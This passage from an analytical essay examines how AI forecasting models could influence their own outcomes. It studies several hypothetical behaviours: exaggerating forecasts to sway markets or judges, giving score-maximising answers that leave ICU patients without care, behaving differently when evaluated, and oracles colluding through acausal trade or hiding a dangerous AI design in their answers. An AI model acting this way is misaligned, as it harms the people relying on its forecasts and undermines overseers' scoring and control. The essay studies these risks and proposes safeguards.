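Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest scoring and shutting down one oracle before starting the next, to prevent a related problem in which oracles work together. They consider oracles restricted to five-bit answers, which are too short to be dangerous individually. Two of these oracles could answer a question with 1,024 possible answers by each supplying half of the answer. If nobody can check one half without the other, both oracles receive their rewards together, and they could gain by spelling out a harmful message between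 them.

For the inflation series, the operator could wait until October's figure is out, open the October forecast, and only then ask about November. The October forecast would then be part of the evidence for the November question, and the model's answer about November couldn't change it. The operator would have to give up forecasts more than a month ahead in this series, or at least leave them out of training. The habit could also survive, since the model would still be answering questions about a world that its earlier forecasts had affected.

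### Contaminated labels

A label is the recorded answer that the operator compares with the forecast. *Counterfactual Oracles* requires that the model's reply not affect the label. The person who produces the label may read the question but not the reply.

Market prices, which Levy used as labels, break this condition if the operator collects them after publishing the forecast. Suppose a live service publishes a forecast in the morning and uses the evening price as the label. Without the forecast, traders would set the price at 50 cents, but they move it 60% of the way toward whatever the service publishes (*k* = 0.6). If the service publishes 80%, the price rises to 68 cents. The forecast is then 12 percentage points from the label instead of 30, and the squared error is 0.014 instead of 0.09.

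Whether exaggerating a forecast improves its score depends on the reward formula. Under the squared difference between forecast and price, 50% is still the best forecast because it matches the evening price. Levy used cross-entropy, which multiplies the logarithms of the forecast probabilities for yes and no by the market's probabilities, adds the results and reverses the sign. For a forecast that matches the price, this loss is smaller when the price is near 0 or 100 cents. With the evening price as the label, forecasting 50% would give a loss of 0.693 and forecasting 80% a loss of 0.667, so exaggerating would reduce the loss. An operator that wants to use prices should record them before it publishes anything, as Levy did. If it can't, it should use the squared difference.

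A judge who has read the forecast can cause the same problem even if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose a question asks whether a new drug will be "widely available" by June, and in June only some pharmacies have it. A judge who hadn't seen a forecast would answer yes with a probability of 60%, and every ten points by which the published forecast exceeds 60% add four points to that probability. This is the straight-line response function again, with *k* = 0.4, and the best-scoring announcement is 80%. Training would therefore reward the model for swaying the judge.

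The judge needs sources that don't quote the forecast, and a question about whether something is widely available in pharmacies should say how many pharmacies that requires. If the judge is a language model, the operator can give it a fixed set of documents with any mention of the forecast removed. A human judge who follows the news may already have seen the forecast.

Limiting the reward limits how far a few bad labels can shift a reported average score. Four of the leaked prices that Levy found were among the 512 questions in the main experiment. A model could lose at most five points on any question, so these four could change the gap in average score between two models by at most 5 × 4/512, or about 0.04. That is less than the trained models' lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 0.2 to 0.3. Similarly, the Brier score can't exceed 1 on a yes-no question, so if 1% of the labels are wrong,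 the average is off by at most 0.01. The limit doesn't stop a model from learning to exploit bad labels that it can recognise.

### Forecasts in later training text

Developers train new language models on text from the web, which includes published forecasts. A later forecaster may therefore have been trained on an earlier one's forecasts. If it has learned to repeat them, the two will make the same mistakes more often, which strengthens the channel between near-identical versions.

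A forecast about AI can also affect its own outcome without persuading anyone, by entering the training data of the models it describes. Suppose a service publishes a 70% chance that the next generation of models will deceive their testers, newspapers repeat it, and developers train those models on the articles. If training on text about deception makes a model more deceptive, the forecast has helped to bring about the deception it predicted.

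*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether text about AI behaviour affects how models behave by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of it. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) made the models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

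AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that this kind of text has only a minor influence on a finished model. Developers later train their models with rewards for solving problems and for giving helpful, honest answers, and these stages should matter much more, according to the article. Its example is Claude 4, which mostly behaved like the assistant its developers wanted rather than like a science fiction villain. The two positions are partly compatible, since an effect can survive later training and still be small.

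Forecasts would also be a tiny part of the training text. If the hypothetical operator publishes 300 words with each of its 10,000 monthly forecasts, it adds about 48 million tokens a year. That is 0.0005% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, and only some of the forecasts would be about AI. The amount of relevant text was deliberately increased in the experiment, so we can't infer from it what effect such a small share would have. An effect on a question about AI is a plausible conjecture, but there is no reason to expect one on a question about a football match.

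An embargo keeps a forecast out of training text until its own question has resolved, but the forecast can still appear in text that affects later questions. The operator could mark its published forecasts so that developers can filter them out, but a newspaper's summary of them would not carry the mark. Bengio and colleagues propose a more thorough approach, which would store most ordinary text as a record that a particular source made a claim on a particular date. A model could then learn that a service had forecast 70% without treating the forecast as a fact. They specify this step as a requirement but have no finished method for it.

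### What a model does after release

Suppose the operator closes every one of these channels during training, so that influencing outcomes never earns the model a reward. When the operator then publishes the forecasts, the model's answers affect outcomes for the first time. The model might go on answering as before, or it might start choosing the answers that produce the best scores.

Rubi and Johannes argue that clean training data can't determine which rule a forecaster learns, because several rules fit the data equally well. An example from Hudson shows how far these rules can diverge. An intensive care unit gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% risk without the extra care and 20% with it.

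| Rule the model has learned | Answer when nobody reads it | Answer when doctors read it | Risk of death afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the risk if nobody reads the forecast | 90% | 90% | 20% | 0.65 |
| Give the answer with the best expected score | 90% | 70% | 90% | 0.13 |

When forecasts are hidden, both rules give 90% and earn the same reward. Once doctors read the forecasts, the second rule causes patients who need care to go without it, but has a much better forecasting record. A model that tried to give a self-consistent forecast would fail, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%.

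#### Reasons to expect honest answers

Rubi and Johannes think that training is more likely to produce a model that reports its probability estimate than one that maximises its score. Both models must estimate the probability, but the score-maximising model must also calculate which answer would score best. In training, this extra calculation never changes the answer, so if learning favours simpler rules, it should favour leaving the calculation out.

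Training also gives a model no signal towards influencing outcomes, as Bengio and colleagues emphasise, so a model that exploits its influence could arise only by accident. They argue that such accidents are rare, but this argument is weaker for a simple habit like exaggeration.

A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post argues that forecasters would obviously care only about the question in front of them, so there is little reason to discuss the alternatives. One of the writers replies that training would probably produce this result, but that nothing in the training pushes towards it, and nobody can yet guarantee it or test for it. Both sides can cite this lack of a training signal, since training neither rewards the model for using its influence nor teaches it to ignore that influence.

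#### Reasons for doubt

Whether a model learns to make later questions easier for itself may depend on the learning algorithm. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles*, a commenter named Ofer imagines an algorithm that replaces all of a model's parameters with random ones after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. This process would eventually end up with a model that keeps succeeding, perhaps because its answers make later questions easier. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts the parameters to improve the answer to the current question. A model that gave up accuracy now for an easier question later would lose reward, and the adjustment would tend to remove the habit. Ofer accepted that the argument doesn't apply to gradient descent.

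Another commenter still worries that a model that plans ahead within one task may naturally keep planning after the task ends, particularly in the real world, where one task runs into the next. Whether this applies to a forecaster may depend on its design. A model that makes 30 searches before it answers gets practice in acting now for a later benefit, while one that turns a fixed set of articles into a single number has nothing to plan.

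The post first claimed that self-confirming forecasts can't arise if a simple program compares a hidden answer with an independent label. Alex Turner objected that the program and the label are physical things that a capable model might alter. In the exchange that followed, the writer came to think that even a model that sincerely wanted its answer to match the label might try to change the label. The operator needs a model that acts as if it can't influence the label, even when it can, which the writer called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". This concern applies to models that pursue goals and can act outside their task, which a forecaster with no tools may never be able to do.

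Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to manipulate outcomes: generalisation from past events, a search by the model for high-scoring answers, a training method that doesn't use gradients, and selection from outside, including economic competition. Selection from outside doesn't require the model to generalise badly. If hospitals bought whichever risk model had the best published record, they would choose the one that scores 0.13 over the one that scores 0.65. An operator can refuse to pick its own checkpoints this way, but it can't control how customers choose between companies.

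#### Keeping the lottery running

The lottery protects better than training on past events against a model that behaves differently on unscored questions. A model can often tell from the dates that a question is old, and could learn to behave differently on new ones. When the lottery is drawn after the model has answered, the model has no such clue about which questions will be scored. *Counterfactual Oracles* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls this a formal guarantee that scored and unscored questions don't noticeably differ. A model that does well on the scored questions should therefore do equally well on the rest.

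The guarantee applies only on average. Suppose a model gives a manipulative answer to one question in 10,000, or one a month for the hypothetical operator. If the operator withholds 5% of forecasts and scores only those, it would publish 19 out of 20 manipulative answers and take an average of 20 months to score the first one. The operator also has to continue the lottery for as long as it publishes forecasts. If it freezes the model and stops scoring, nothing corrects a change in behaviour.

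Comparing answers instead of outcomes needs far fewer questions. The operator could ask the model each question twice, once with a note that nobody will read the forecast and once with a note describing a large audience and how it reacts. Questions like the stadium vote are the most informative, because an honest model should forecast 70% both times, while a score-maximising one should move to 76.7% when told about the audience. If each answer varies randomly by about 10 percentage points, 18 such questions would bring that difference to two standard errors. At *k* = 0.03, it would take about 2,000 questions, compared with hundreds of millions if the operator relied on outcomes.

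The model may recognise this check and change its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which AI systems did this when they detected that they were being evaluated. A good result would therefore be only mildly reassuring, although a bad one would still be a clear warning.

### Coordination without communication

The most speculative possibility is that advanced forecasters could help one another without exchanging messages. *Acausal trade* describes how two agents can each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it.

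In the example of the evenly balanced shares, two forecasting services could both improve their scores by forecasting 100% instead of 50%. Each independently withholds 5% of its forecasts, so when one service's forecast is scored, the other's is nearly always public. If both say 50%, each has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If both say 100%, the shares rise 80% of the time and each scores 0.20. But either one could then improve its own score to 0.16 by switching to 80%, which would worsen the other's to 0.32. Because this is a prisoner's dilemma, ordinary training would lead each service to switch and eventually bring both back to 50%. Two forecasters that reasoned alike, and knew it, might stay at 100% because each expected the other to do the same.

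*hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a more extreme scenario, in which each of two oracles hides in its answer a design for a dangerous AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. The oracles must be able to predict each other, care enough about their scores to cooperate, and fit the design into their answers, and someone must then build the AI. According to the post, the danger depends on how the oracles make decisions, their incentives and the operator's precautions. A forecast given as a whole-number percentage holds less than seven bits of information, so 10,000 such forecasts hold about eight kilobytes. Written explanations would leave much more room for a design.

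A commenter on that post proposed having each forecaster assume that every system that reasons as it does has given a blank answer, so that it has no partner to cooperate with. Nobody has shown how to train a model to assume this, and another commenter doubts that one forecaster's blank answer reveals anything about what the other knows. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce forecasters that consider only the direct effects of their answers, but they concede that a clever model could behave this way throughout training and cooperate later.

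A shared draw would help here too. If both services withhold the same questions, neither will have published anything that could improve the other's score on them.
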